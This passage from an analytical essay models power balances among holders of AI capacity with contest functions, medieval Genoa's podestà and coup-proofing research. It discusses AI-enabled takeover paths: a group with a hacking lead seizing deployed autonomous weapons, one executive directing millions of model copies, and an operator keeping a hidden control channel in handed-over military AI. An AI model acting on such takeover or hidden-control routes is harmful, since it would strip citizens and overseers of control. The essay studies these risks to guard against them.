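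If three holders have powers of 3, 4 and 5, none of them attacks, even though any two together can beat the third. After a win, the stronger partner would have more than half of the remaining power and would eliminate the weaker. If the holders of 3 and 4 removed the holder of 5, the holder of 4 would then remove the holder of 3. If the holder of 5 joined either of the others, it would then remove that partner. The weaker partner can work this out in advance, so it refuses to join.

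If a fourth holder with a power of 10 joins, it lacks a majority of the new total of 22, and the other three have 12 between them. They can eliminate the newcomer, and they will, because each of them knows that the three can live together afterwards. The newcomer can survive only by splitting them. It might offer the holder with 5 a permanent partnership, since together they could remove the holders with 3 and 4. But nothing would then stop the newcomer from breaking its word and eliminating its partner. It cannot make a believable promise to any one or two of the others, because it is stronger than any pair of them. Even the holders with 4 and 5 have only 9 together.

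Hwang finds something similar in a model of alliances between social classes, where the others may combine to exclude a class that is politically stronger than they are when economic conflict is severe. These results contradict an older view, which Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to Gordon Tullock, that a junta tends to shrink until one man is left. If three members have power of 3, 4 and 5, the junta stops shrinking at three. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, also found conditions under which self-interest alone preserves every state, although they described their model's world as abstract.

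More holders do not always make a balance safer. If another holder with a power of 4 joined holders with powers of 3, 4 and 5, three of the four could eliminate the fourth and then stop. Anyone proposing to spread AI capacity more widely would have to ask whether the new holder would form a stable group with the existing holders or be eliminated by them.

The balance among the original three holders ends if the one with strength 5 grows past 7, because it can then defeat the holders with strengths 3 and 4 together. That is growth by a factor of 1.4 while the others stay the same, so a holder can break a balance without having several times the strength of its rivals. The model makes the strong assumption that the larger side always wins and loses nothing. It also leaves out the possibility that a victor could take over a rival's data centres and copy its models, becoming stronger with each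 victory. That would give the remaining holders more reason to fear an attack on any one of them.

### How strongly an advantage decides the outcome

To drop the assumption that the larger side always wins, economists use a contest function, which turns the forces of two sides into a probability. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses the most common one:

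p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

A and B are the forces of the two sides, p is A's chance of winning, and m is decisiveness. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) treats m as a crucial determinant of how conflicts end. As m approaches zero, the outcome becomes a matter of chance and force hardly affects it. As m grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win, which is Lanchester's case.

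| Advantage of the stronger side | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 51% | 52% | 57% | 72% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 55% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 98% | over 99.99% |

Under the same function, to have a 90 per cent chance of victory a holder must be nine times as strong as its opponents if m is 1, about twice as strong if m is 3, and a quarter stronger if m is 10. The lead needed to break a balance therefore depends on how decisive the fighting is.

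When decisiveness (m) is high, small changes in strength can greatly change who is likely to win. Suppose the strongest holder has 6.5 units of force and the coalition against it has 7. At m = 10, the coalition wins about two times in three. If the strongest holder then grows to 7.5, it wins about two times in three. At m = 1, the same growth raises its chance of winning from 48 to 52 per cent. Hirshleifer (1995) concludes in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that a system in which everyone defends their own resources can last only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive.

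Low decisiveness also has the drawback that a weaker attacker is more likely to win. A holder with 5 that attacks a coalition of 7 wins only 3 per cent of the time when decisiveness is high (m = 10), but 42 per cent of the time when it is low (m = 1). A reckless ruler who thinks he will lose office anyway might accept those odds. In a noisy contest, the punishment for failing is mostly what deters him.

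Defenders usually have some advantage from their position. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) represents this by weighting each side's term in the function. If the defender's weight is three times the attacker's, an attacker who is 1.5 times as strong wins 53 per cent of the time at m = 3, down from 77 per cent with equal weights. At m = 10, the attacker still wins 95 per cent of the time. A fixed defensive advantage therefore helps least when m is high, which is also when a small lead is most dangerous.

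### When the gap matters more than the ratio

The function above depends only on the ratio of the two forces, so a balance survives if everyone grows at the same rate. Hirshleifer argues that the difference between the forces can matter instead. He expects the ratio to decide fights on an open battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never tire. The difference is the better guide, in his view, where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. The chance of winning then follows an S-shaped curve:

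p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

Here k has the same role as m in the first function. If k is 0.1, a holder with 12 units facing a coalition with 10 wins 55 per cent of the time. If both sides grow tenfold, to 120 and 100, the holder wins 88 per cent of the time. Equal growth for everyone would therefore slowly destroy a balance under this function, though not under the first. This matters for AI because every holder's capability may rise quickly even if the ratios between them stay the same.

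Under the second function, one side may also give up. In Hirshleifer's example, two sides compete for a prize worth 400 to one and 100 to the other, with k at 0.04. The side that values the prize more invests about 66 in fighting, and the other side's best reply is to invest nothing, which still leaves it a 7 per cent chance of winning the prize, or a 7 per cent share of it. A ruler fighting for his office, and perhaps his life, could value victory four times as much as citizens defending a rule about searches. The citizens may then submit even though they have the means to resist. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* extends the analysis to four outcomes (peace, submission, insurgency and war) and finds that better weapons drive conflict more often than they settle it.

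Very little evidence shows which function is right or what value m has. Jia and Skaperdas find only a small empirical literature, much of it based on a collection of historical battles that usually lasted a day at most, and Hwang reports no consensus on which of the two forms is right. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) used battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout, alongside leadership, morale and surprise. But Hwang cites Stephen Biddle's argument that the way modern armies use their forces can make superior numbers almost irrelevant. Battles between armies are also weak evidence about a government trying to control its own population.

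### Cyberattack, drones and occupation

No single value of m will fit every kind of coercive capacity. In a cyberattack, a flaw that only the attacker knows about can give access to thousands of machines at once, and having a larger staff doesn't help the defender. A small lead in finding such flaws could decide a surprise attack, which suggests a high m for the first hours. After that, defenders repair the flaw, restore their backups, and fall back on machines that were never connected to the network. If defenders have AI of similar quality and search their own software first, a lead may help the attacker much less.

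Drones in open country come closer to the conditions of the square law, since operators can aim at individual targets and concentrate many drones on a few of them. That suggests a fairly high m, but jamming, short range and limited supplies of batteries and explosives all reduce the effect of numbers. By 2025 both armies in Ukraine were using drones on a very large scale, and the front was still moving slowly. Since the two sides had similar drones, the war is better evidence about parity than about the effects of a large lead.

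Of the three, holding territory is probably where a lead in force has been least decisive. The United States and its allies had far more firepower than the Taliban for twenty years and still failed to keep control of Afghanistan. The Taliban had all the conditions Hirshleifer lists: places to hide, an enemy with poor information about who they were, and an enemy that eventually tired of the war and withdrew.

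AI could weaken each of those conditions. Cameras and data analysis leave fewer places to hide and let an occupier find out who lives where. Machines don't tire during a long occupation, and no families press for their return. So the value of m for controlling a population may rise as surveillance improves, even if nobody builds a better weapon. An advantage in force that was too small to hold a hostile city in 2005 might be large enough later. This is an inference from Hirshleifer's conditions, and no one has measured it.

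### What a lead is worth in months

People usually describe a lead in AI as a number of months. To compare it with the thresholds above, we need to know how fast coercive capacity grows. The following illustrative calculation assumes that the strongest holder's capacity doubles every four months while the others' capacity stays constant. The last column assumes that a measure of AI capability doubles every four months and that coercive capacity grows only with its square root, so capability must rise fourfold for capacity to double.

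| What the growth achieves | Growth needed | Months, if capacity doubles every four | Months, with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of victory at m = 10, from equality | 1.25 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 grows past 3 and 4 together | 1.4 times | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 90% chance of victory at m = 3, from equality | 2.08 times | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 90% chance of victory at m = 1, from equality | 9 times | 12.7 | 25.4 |

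A two-month lead is enough to end the balance between 3, 4 and 5 under the first assumption, and it takes a lead of about four months under the second. If the fighting is noisy, even a year's lead might not be enough.

Faster growth shortens all of these times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 each year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, and improvements made after training add roughly another factor of three. Together, these increase effective computation more than thirtyfold a year. If coercive capacity grew at that pace, it would increase by a factor of 1.4 in about five weeks. But these figures measure inputs to AI models, and thirty times as much effective computation does not make a police force thirty times as strong.

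No one has shown that AI benchmarks track coercive capacity. A system that solves twice as many mathematics problems may be no better at planning a raid. Coercive capacity could also stay flat for a year and then jump in a week, because a system that is only slightly better at breaking into networks might get past a defence that stopped every earlier system.

With that warning, the measured gaps imply leads on both sides of the threshold of 1.4. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. Around the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to eight months. On the illustration's first assumption, a three-month lag gives the leader about 1.7 times the capacity of those who follow, and an eight-month lag gives it four times. With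 the square root, the figures are 1.3 and 2. We therefore cannot tell from the published gaps whether a balance between the leader and everyone else would hold.

Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and they leave out two things that could make the real gap wider. First, the most capable model may be one that its developer has not released and that outsiders cannot test. Second, downloading a model does not provide the computing power to run it, and someone with a hundredth of the leader's computing power can run only about a hundredth as many copies. The gap between two leading firms, however, may be much smaller than the lag of open-weight models.

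### Whether leads will grow

Forethought expects leads to widen once AI systems surpass human experts at AI research, because the leading project could then use its own systems to develop better algorithms and extend its lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to expect a large effect. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. Once AI systems do about as much of this work as humans, total research effort should therefore start to grow very quickly.

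The opposing case is that research requires experiments as well as thinking. The same paper accepts that progress will speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, than in fields like mathematics. AI research has features of both. A system can write and check code very quickly, but testing an idea for a large model can require a large training run, and a million artificial researchers would have to share the same chips. Rivals can also catch up by hiring people, reading publications, studying the leader's products or stealing its models. Much of the dispute depends on how much AI research can be done with small experiments.

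A leader's advantage in capacity can grow even if followers stay the same number of months behind. If capacity doubles every four months, a holder four months behind has half the leader's capacity. If automated research later lets everyone double their capacity every month, a holder four months behind has only a sixteenth of the leader's. A rule that kept every holder within four months of the leader would protect a balance in the first case but probably not in the second.

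Hardware slows this down, because a design for a better drone has no effect until somebody builds a factory and finds motors and batteries. Suppose the leader completes a design two months before its rivals, and that the leader and each rival then need a year to set up production and make 100 drones a month. For two months the leader has drones and the rivals have none. A year after the leader's production starts, it has 1,200 drones and each rival has 1,000, a ratio of only 1.2. Most of the danger falls in those first two months, and rivals would have had a year before then to notice the factory.

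Cyberattacks avoid the delay because copying software takes almost no time. Forethought describes how a group with a strong lead in hacking could take control of robots and autonomous weapons that the state's military has already deployed. The group would need no factory, and each unit it captured would also be one its opponents lost. If a holder with 5 units captured 1 from a coalition with 7, each side would have 6. Automating more of a country's force would give such a group more to capture.

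### Who can use the best systems

All these calculations treat a firm or government as a single holder with one level of capability, but the people inside it may have very different access. Forethought calls it "exclusive access" when only a few people can use the most capable systems. This can arise in two ways.

One kind of lead is a gap between projects. Developing a leading model could become so expensive that only one firm can afford it, a government could merge its country's projects into one, or automated research could let a single project get far ahead of the others. Outsiders have some chance of noticing such a gap, because they can compare published models and a government merger would be hard to hide.

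The other is a gap within a project, which does not show up in comparisons between firms. A chief executive or senior official could restrict the newest system to a handful of people, citing security or the productive use of scarce computing power, which are often good reasons. If three firms with identical models all did this, the balance would be among three small groups, and nobody else in those firms could use the models to resist. One person might direct millions of copies to design weapons, plan a campaign or look for legal loopholes, with no human engineer there to warn anyone. That person's lead over colleagues with an older model or none could be larger than any firm's lead over another.

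Besides wide sharing, Forethought recommends security measures that hold even against a project's own senior executives. It also proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. This is the closest of these proposals to Madison's arithmetic, because the law would set a limit that population no longer does. To choose that limit, a legislature would need to know how many systems the rest of the country's forces could defeat, which depends on the same unknown values of m. A cautious legislature would set the limit far below its best estimate, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

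### Why a growing lead can start a fight

A lead can be dangerous before it is large enough to win with, because others may attack to stop it from growing that large. Explanations of war usually start from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want. An essay from IGCC (2025), the University of California's institute on global conflict and cooperation, describes the modern theory of war as a question about bargaining: if both sides can foresee the likely result, why don't they agree to it without fighting?

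In 1995, James Fearon gave several reasons why rational states might go to war. Two of them are that each side hides its real strength and determination, so they disagree about the likely result, and that one side cannot commit to keeping an agreement. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that a large and rapid shift in power creates this second problem, and that it can lead to war even when both sides have complete information. The side that is about to become stronger can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise.

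Suppose two holders dispute control of something worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. A war costs each of them 10 and gives the winner everything from then on. The older power would have a 70 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 30 per cent chance next year, because the other is growing.

1. If the older power attacks now, it can expect 70 minus the cost of 10, which is 60.
2. If it waits, 90 will be left next year. The rising power could then expect 63 minus 10 from a war, which is 53, so it will not settle for less than that.
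3. At most 37 is left for the older power next year. Even if the rising power hands over all 10 of this year's value as well, the older power gets only 47.
4. Since 60 is more than 47, the older power attacks now, although a war destroys 20 that the two could have divided.

If its chances fell only to 60 per cent, waiting could bring it as much as 74, and a peaceful bargain would be possible. Peace would also be possible with the original shift if each side lost 30 in a war, because attacking now would be worth only 40 while waiting could be worth 67. Wars of this kind need a shift that is large, quick and visible in advance, and a first strike that brings the attacker fairly small losses.

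AI could create all of these conditions. If capacity doubles every four months, an AI firm might go from harmless to too powerful for its own government to resist within a year. The government could decide to seize the firm's data centres while it still can, and the firm, expecting this, has a reason to conceal its progress or act first. Rival states face the same problem with each other. A cyberattack on a data centre costs far less than a conventional war, which makes striking early more tempting.

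Openness about capabilities therefore has mixed effects. If other holders can see a lead coming, they have time to form a coalition, but they also face a deadline for attacking. If they can't see it, no one attacks first, but the leader may pass the threshold before anyone reacts. Openness is safest when capabilities grow slowly enough that no single advance is worth going to war to stop.

The holders with 3 and 4 may also fail to stop the holder with 5, even if they learn that it will grow to 8 next year. Together they can still defeat it now, by 7 to 5, but the holder with 4 would then eliminate the holder with 3. The weakest holder is therefore lost whether or not it joins the attack, and has no reason to help. The holder with 4 could solve this by cutting its own strength to 3. The two would then have 6, enough to beat 5, and neither could eliminate the other afterwards because neither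 would have more than half of the remaining strength. An exact tie is unrealistic, but two roughly equal holders could reach a similar understanding if each is easier to defend than to attack. The holder with 4 could make the same cut even when the holder with 5 is not about to grow, so the peace among the three is less secure than it first appears.

The growing holder could also prevent the attack by giving the others access to each new capability as it acquires it, so that its lead never becomes large enough to fight over. It would have to share while it was still weak enough to need the others' agreement, because a promise to share later has the same defect as the offer that the holder with 10 made to the holder with 5.

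## What happened where armed force was divided

For most of a century, neither of two clans in medieval Genoa could trust the other to be the stronger one. The Manecianos and the Carmadinos both descended from a tenth-century viscount, and each had its own fighters and clients. Shortly after 1096 the Genoese founded a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls, but it had no power over the clans. Avner Greif's *Building a State* reconstructs how the two clans kept the peace without a ruler, why they later went to war, and how an outsider with a small armed following ended the fighting.

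### Peace between two clans

In Greif's model, each clan repeatedly decides how much to spend on fighters and whether to attack. A clan that wins a war takes all the city's later income from trade, but it bears the cost of the war and loses its share of the income from joint piracy, which needs both clans. Neither clan attacks if both keep enough fighters.

This kind of peace gave both clans a reason to keep the city poorer than it could have been. Genoa's best source of wealth was trading privileges, such as ports and lower customs duties, which foreign rulers granted to cities whose navies they wanted as allies or at least as neutrals. Each new privilege made Genoa more valuable to control, but reduced the income from piracy because the Genoese had to stop raiding whoever had granted it. Both clans then needed more fighters to deter each other. If a privilege brought a clan 5 a year but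 forced it to spend 6 more on defence, the clan was better off without it.

Greif compares Genoa with Pisa, whose population was at most 60 per cent of Genoa's. By 1154 Pisa held privileges from Byzantium to Spain, while Genoa had none in Byzantium, Egypt or North Africa. A single clan, the Visconti, dominated Pisa and so did not have to worry about strengthening a rival. Two cities are a small sample, but by 1143 Genoa's clans were already building walls and towers against each other, even though the city was at peace.

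An outside enemy then made cooperation safer. In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa marched into Italy to reimpose his control. Any clan that seized Genoa would have been weakened by war at home and then had to face him, so seizing the city was worth less. The clans shared the consulate again, and by 1162 Genoa had privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean.

In 1164 civil war resumed in Germany and the threat receded. Controlling the city was now much more lucrative and less dangerous. The families that had governed together for ten years fought each other from 1164 to 1169 and again from 1189 to 1194. A local chronicler wrote that citizens rarely walked in the city without armour.

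### How a weak outsider kept the peace

In 1194 Emperor Henry VI demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. Refusing would have helped Pisa, but the Carmadino clan would not contribute and threatened to found a rival commune. The emperor's agent proposed a podestà, an outsider to serve as the city's judge, administrator and military leader. When this podestà died on the campaign, the Genoese appointed another without asking the emperor, and they kept the system until 1339. The office alone did not guarantee peace. The Genoese had already tried a podestà from Brescia in 1191, and the factions had gone back to fighting when his term ended.

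A podestà usually served for one year. The commune paid him generously, and he brought his own judges and soldiers, a force that Greif calls "neither negligible nor considerable". Greif argues that he kept order because he was too weak to seize power but strong enough to decide a fight between the clans. Vito Vitale saw him as a professional administrator, but that does not explain why the clans had failed to cooperate under the consuls. Jacques Heers stressed his military power, which does not explain why he never made himself dictator.

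The ratio form of the contest function, with a decisiveness of 3, shows how this could work. This example assumes that each clan has 10 units of force and the podestà has 4.

| Who fights | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| One clan attacks the other and the podestà stays out | 50% |
| One clan attacks and the podestà joins the defender | 27% |
| The podestà attacks one clan alone | 6% |
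| The podestà attacks both clans together | under 1% |
| A clan that has grown to 16 attacks and the podestà joins the defender | 60% |

The podestà would help an attacked clan only if it also fought, because he would almost certainly lose alone. This gave the clan a reason to fight. An attacker could try to bribe him, and together they would win 73 per cent of the time. But once the attacker controlled the city, it would never pay him more than the cost of driving him out, which was low because his force was so weak. His salary depended on no clan dominating Genoa at the end of his term, so he had no reason to change sides as long as the salary was worth more than the bribe he could expect to collect.

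A clan could also have won over the podestà through marriage or business, so the city barred him and his close relatives from marrying, trading or even socialising with the Genoese, and from buying property. A council drawn from different parts of the city chose him, which kept any one clan from controlling the selection. After his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and he paid fines for any breaches before he left. He and his soldiers then had to stay away for several years. Other Italian cities also hired podestàs, so he had a reputation to protect.

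No podestà ever tried to take control of Genoa. Its long-distance trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3 per cent over the previous three decades. Peace probably explains some of this, although many Italian cities prospered in the thirteenth century. Greif's explanation of how the office worked relies mostly on the close fit between its rules and his model. But a city would also want rules against favouritism if the podestà was only an administrator, as Vitale argued.

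The system was less effective against ambitious locals. Guglielmo Boccanegra, a Genoese, tried to establish one-man rule between 1257 and 1262 (discussed in *L'architettura istituzionale del Comune di Genova*). Because he was not a podestà, the rules that isolated podestàs from local politics did not apply to him.

### Why the arrangement failed

The podestà deterred the clans from fighting but gave them no reason to disarm. Each had to keep up with the other, so both went on fortifying their houses, recruiting clients and teaching their members to take revenge. Families outside the clans also grew rich from trade and formed armed factions. Other families joined by contract into groups called *alberghi*, usually under the surname of the most powerful clan among them.

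As the city grew richer, a successful revolt became more profitable, while the punishment for a failed one stayed limited. The clans' relative strength also mattered. In the table's last row, a clan that has grown to 16 units will probably beat the other clan and the podestà combined. Giving the podestà 12 units would cut the attacker's chance of winning to 28 per cent, but would also make him stronger than the clan he was protecting.

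From 1311 Genoa tried to restore order through strong rulers, and after 1339 the podestà system no longer worked. The city had 39 revolts and civil wars in the next two hundred years. Greif calls the system self-undermining because the behaviour it encouraged slowly destroyed the conditions it needed. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) develops this idea into a general account of how institutions bring about their own end. A balance among holders of AI capacity could also undermine itself if the peace it provides leaves each of them free to build more.

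### Rulers who divide their own forces

In Genoa the rival forces were older than the state. Many modern rulers have created rivals to their own armies, such as presidential guards, militarised police or militias, so that no single force can seize power alone. This strategy is called counterbalancing. Rulers have good reason to fear coups. The draft paper *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* lists 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded.

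De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tests counterbalancing with data on many countries' security forces and sixteen case studies. She finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who use it. This may be because plotters find it harder to coordinate across separate organisations, or because some soldiers have a reason to resist, such as the risk that a new regime would disband their unit. She finds that resistance explains most of the effect.

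De Bruin's later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), uses a wider dataset covering 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She counts a force as a counterweight if it is outside the regular army's chain of command and close enough to the capital to intervene in a coup. She again finds that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, but also that resentment in the regular army can provoke new attempts. An earlier paper of hers on developing states, which Hamilton College summarises in *De Bruin presents on coups and civil war*, likewise found that counterbalancing often provokes the coups it is meant to prevent.

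The danger of a coup is probably greatest while the new force is still being built, because officers have a reason to act before it becomes a strong rival. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) therefore asks how dictators manage to divide their forces without provoking the army, and builds on research that treats timing as essential. De Bruin also argues that counterbalancing can turn a coup into a civil war. If soldiers resist and neither side wins quickly, two armed forces fight for control of the state.

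### Why the statistical results disagree

Other researchers have found less benefit. The review *Coup proofing latent concept and measurement* notes that Jonathan Powell found in 2012 no significant relationship between the number of effective ground combat organisations and coup attempts or their outcomes. The review attributes the mixed findings partly to differences in the type of force, the data and the stage of the coup studied.

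Powell's measure differs from De Bruin's. It is usually calculated as

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one organisation's share of all ground troops. If an army has 90,000 soldiers and a presidential guard has 10,000, N is about 1.2. If two armies have 50,000 each, N is 2. De Bruin's count could record one counterweight in both countries. If a small guard can hold the palace overnight while other units decide what to do, her count captures something that N almost misses. But if the rival must be able to defeat the army, N is the better measure. The two results can therefore both be right.

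In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) set out to explain a finding that dividing the military had no effect. In their account, the risk of coup attempts falls as a state moves from one dominant force towards two of similar strength, then rises if it divides them further. A test for a straight-line relationship could average the fall and the rise and find no effect. Their account would fit De Bruin's finding that new forces can provoke attempts, although she attributes this to resentment among soldiers, while they focus on the number and relative strength of the forces.

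All these estimates are harder to interpret because plotters choose when to act. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that they act mostly when they expect to win. If a rival force deters the weakest plots, the remaining attempts should succeed more often, which would hide some of the force's protective effect. If it instead provokes hasty, badly prepared attempts, more will fail, and the force will seem more protective than it is. A lower success rate alone therefore does not show how much the rival force contributed.

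Results also depend on which other variables a study includes. The economist Martin Gassebner and his co-authors ran over three million versions of their statistical models, testing 66 proposed causes of coups across 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They single out slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence as especially likely to lead to coups. A ruler who divides the army may already face all three, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of dividing it.

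*The Myth of Coup-proofing* examines the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and finds that sophisticated methods of preventing coups ended runs of repeated coups and kept rulers in office longer. But rulers still faced a high risk of a coup during those long periods in office. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that measures against coups also make armies less effective in battle.

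Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that a rival force can help defeat a coup once it has begun, but much weaker evidence that it prevents coup attempts.

### Protecting the ruler or protecting the public

Coup studies count a ruler's survival as a success, but citizens may well disagree, especially if the ruler is the one breaking the law. Still, coups are seldom a remedy. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* notes that most successful coups in authoritarian regimes replace one authoritarian with another.

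Sheena Greitens, in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), argues that dividing security agencies can increase violence against civilians. A dictator who mainly fears a coup tends to create several competing agencies and staff them from a narrow, trusted group. One who mainly fears a popular uprising tends to prefer a unified agency that recruits more widely. She finds that the first design usually leads to more violence. Rival agencies keep information from each other, so they know less about who the real opponents are and punish people more indiscriminately. They may also compete to impress the dictator with their severity. Officers from a narrow group have fewer ties to the people they police, so they learn less from them and have less reason to hold back.

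Her main cases are Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea, and she uses archival records and data on state violence to follow changes within each country. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's government brought competing agencies under central control in the early 1950s, and violence later fell. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos divided his security forces further and filled important posts with relatives and people from his home region, and violence increased. Comparing a country with itself over time rules out many differences between countries as explanations, but a dictator's fear could still lead him both to divide the agencies and to order more killing.

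Her finding does not mean that citizens are safe under a unified secret police. East Germany's Stasi, one of her additional cases, killed relatively few people because it had informers throughout society and could stop opposition early. Fewer deaths are a benefit, but East Germans had very little power to limit their government.

Dividing armed force can fail both the ruler and the public, as it did in Sudan. Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces partly to protect himself from his own army. In April 2019 their commander joined the army in removing him. That June, members of the force took part in killing more than a hundred people at a protest camp in Khartoum. In April 2023 the army and the Rapid Support Forces went to war with each other, and the fighting forced millions of people from their homes.

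The commune paid the podestà and audited his conduct, and the clans had force of their own. A presidential guard, by contrast, usually depends on the president for its pay, weapons and legal authority. It may resist an army that tries to remove him, but it has no similar reason to resist when he cancels an election. It therefore doesn't meet the earlier condition that a force be independent of the ruler it would have to restrain.

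Genoa also had an institution that protected the city's creditors from whoever was in power. After Venice defeated it in 1381, the city could not pay its debts and gave its creditors control over various tax revenues. The creditors formed the Bank of San Giorgio, which came to administer much of Genoa's territory. As Greif recounts, Machiavelli later observed that anyone who took over the city had to respect the bank's rights, because it had arms, money and influence. Its members could resist a ruler together because they shared an organisation and an interest that he could not easily divide. Genoese who had lent the city nothing did not have the same protection.

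### Guards who can depose the ruler

Counterbalancing is one response to what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A force strong enough to protect a ruler from enemies is also strong enough to depose him. On the usual view, a greater threat from enemies should make coups more likely, because the ruler has to strengthen the army to meet it and a stronger army is harder to control.

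R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev challenged this view in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). They pointed out that officers who take over a state must then face its enemies themselves. A severe threat therefore makes a coup less attractive, because the new rulers might soon lose everything they had won.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that ruling is worth 10 to the officers, their pay is worth 4, and a coup would succeed 60 per cent of the time. With no outside enemy, a coup is worth 6 to them on average, so they attempt it. Now suppose there is a strong enemy, which a united state would defeat 80 per cent of the time but a state weakened by a coup only 40 per cent of the time. A coup is then worth 0.6 × 0.4 × 10, or 2.4, while loyalty is worth 0.8 × 4, or 3.2, so the officers stay loyal. Barbarossa's invasion affected the Genoese clans in much the same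 way.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, uncertainty about threats is more dangerous to the ruler than the threats themselves. Coups remain possible because the ruler and the officers may disagree about the danger. In the example, a ruler who believes the enemy is strong can cut the officers' pay to 3.1 and still expect loyalty. But the officers may know that the enemy is weak, and that the state would win 95 per cent of the time if united and 75 per cent of the time if weakened by a coup. A coup would then be worth 4.5 to them, and loyalty at that pay only about 2.9. To keep them loyal, the ruler would have to pay more than 4.7.

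The argument concerns the ruler's safety and does not imply any benefit to the public. A government that exaggerates a foreign threat may make its officers more loyal and also get its citizens to accept more restrictions.

### What carries over to automated forces

Human soldiers are often reluctant to fire on one another. They may have trained together, and many don't think a quarrel between generals is worth dying for. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that officers in a coup want above all to avoid a bloody fight within the army and end up on the winning side. This helps explain why a small guard can matter, because units that joined the plot expecting an easy victory may withdraw if the guard shows it will fight. But the same reluctance is also why many coups meet no resistance, since loyal soldiers don't want to shoot their comrades either.

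Machines would not share this reluctance unless someone built it in. An automated guard that always resisted an unlawful takeover could therefore deter plotters better than human guards do, but if deterrence failed, the two sides would be more likely to fight. De Bruin's finding about resistance applies only partly to automated guards. Thousands of human guards might each have a reason to resist, such as a job to lose, and a plotter would have to win over or frighten many of them. But one commander might decide whether an automated guard resists, and a plotter could bribe or capture that commander.

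Human soldiers also often join the side they expect to win. When Spanish officers seized parliament in February 1981, the king contacted senior commanders and then appeared on television in uniform after one in the morning, ordering the armed forces to uphold the constitution. Officers who might have joined the coup saw that it lacked his support, and it collapsed later that day.

Broadcasts would not sway automated units, so plotters would lose one of their main methods, which is to seize a television station and announce that they have already won. Defenders would also lose the chance to break up a coup by persuading those carrying it out, although the few people who commanded the machines could still change sides. If these commanders trusted computer forecasts of the result, the weaker side might surrender without a fight. That would save lives, but a fairly small lead could then decide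 who ruled.

Speed may be the biggest difference between these cases and a conflict involving AI. The Spanish coup lasted about eighteen hours, long enough for commanders to learn what was happening and choose a side. Greif's podestà also needed time, because his threat depended on seeing whether the attacked clan fought back. If a cyberattack disabled a rival's machines within minutes, a guard that had to wait for orders might never act. A government could let the guard respond automatically, but a false alarm could then start a battle between two parts of the same state. A slower guard on a separate network, with enough equipment to survive the first attack, would reduce that risk and still make a quick victory harder.

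The podestà's departure at the end of his year would be difficult to copy with military AI. When he and his soldiers left the city, his influence there mostly ended. An outside operator of military AI could hand over every machine and still keep a hidden way to control them. Finding it would take auditors much longer than the fifteen days allowed for examining a podestà's conduct, and would require much rarer skills.

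Automation also weakens the usual motive for dividing force, which has been rulers' fear of their own soldiers. Someone with machines that reliably obeyed him would have less reason to maintain rival forces. A division that protected the public would have to come from people he could not overrule, as it did in Genoa, and they would have to establish it while they still had enough force to insist on it.

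## Whether surveillance in both directions limits the stronger side

Most citizens will never command armed machines, but nearly all already carry a camera. If watching a government could restrain it as effectively as a rival force can, a country could spread power among many people without creating many armies. *The Challenge of an Open Society*, by the physicist and novelist David Brin, makes the best-known case for this. It is the first chapter of his late-1990s book *The Transparent Society*, which argues that people stay free by being able to see what the powerful do.

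### Two cities full of cameras

Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post and hardly any street crime. In the first, only the police see the pictures. In the second, anyone can view any camera from a wristwatch, including the ones inside police headquarters and the camera control room. A police officer arresting a teenage shoplifter in the second city follows procedure because she knows that strangers may be watching.

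He thinks these two cities are the only options. Cameras keep getting smaller and cheaper, and the police and the rich will have them regardless of the law, so a ban would mainly lead them to hide the cameras. He values privacy, but he expects people to protect it best when they can see who is spying on them. Diners in a crowded restaurant seldom stare at each other, because someone would notice. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a snoop could look through a hole unnoticed.

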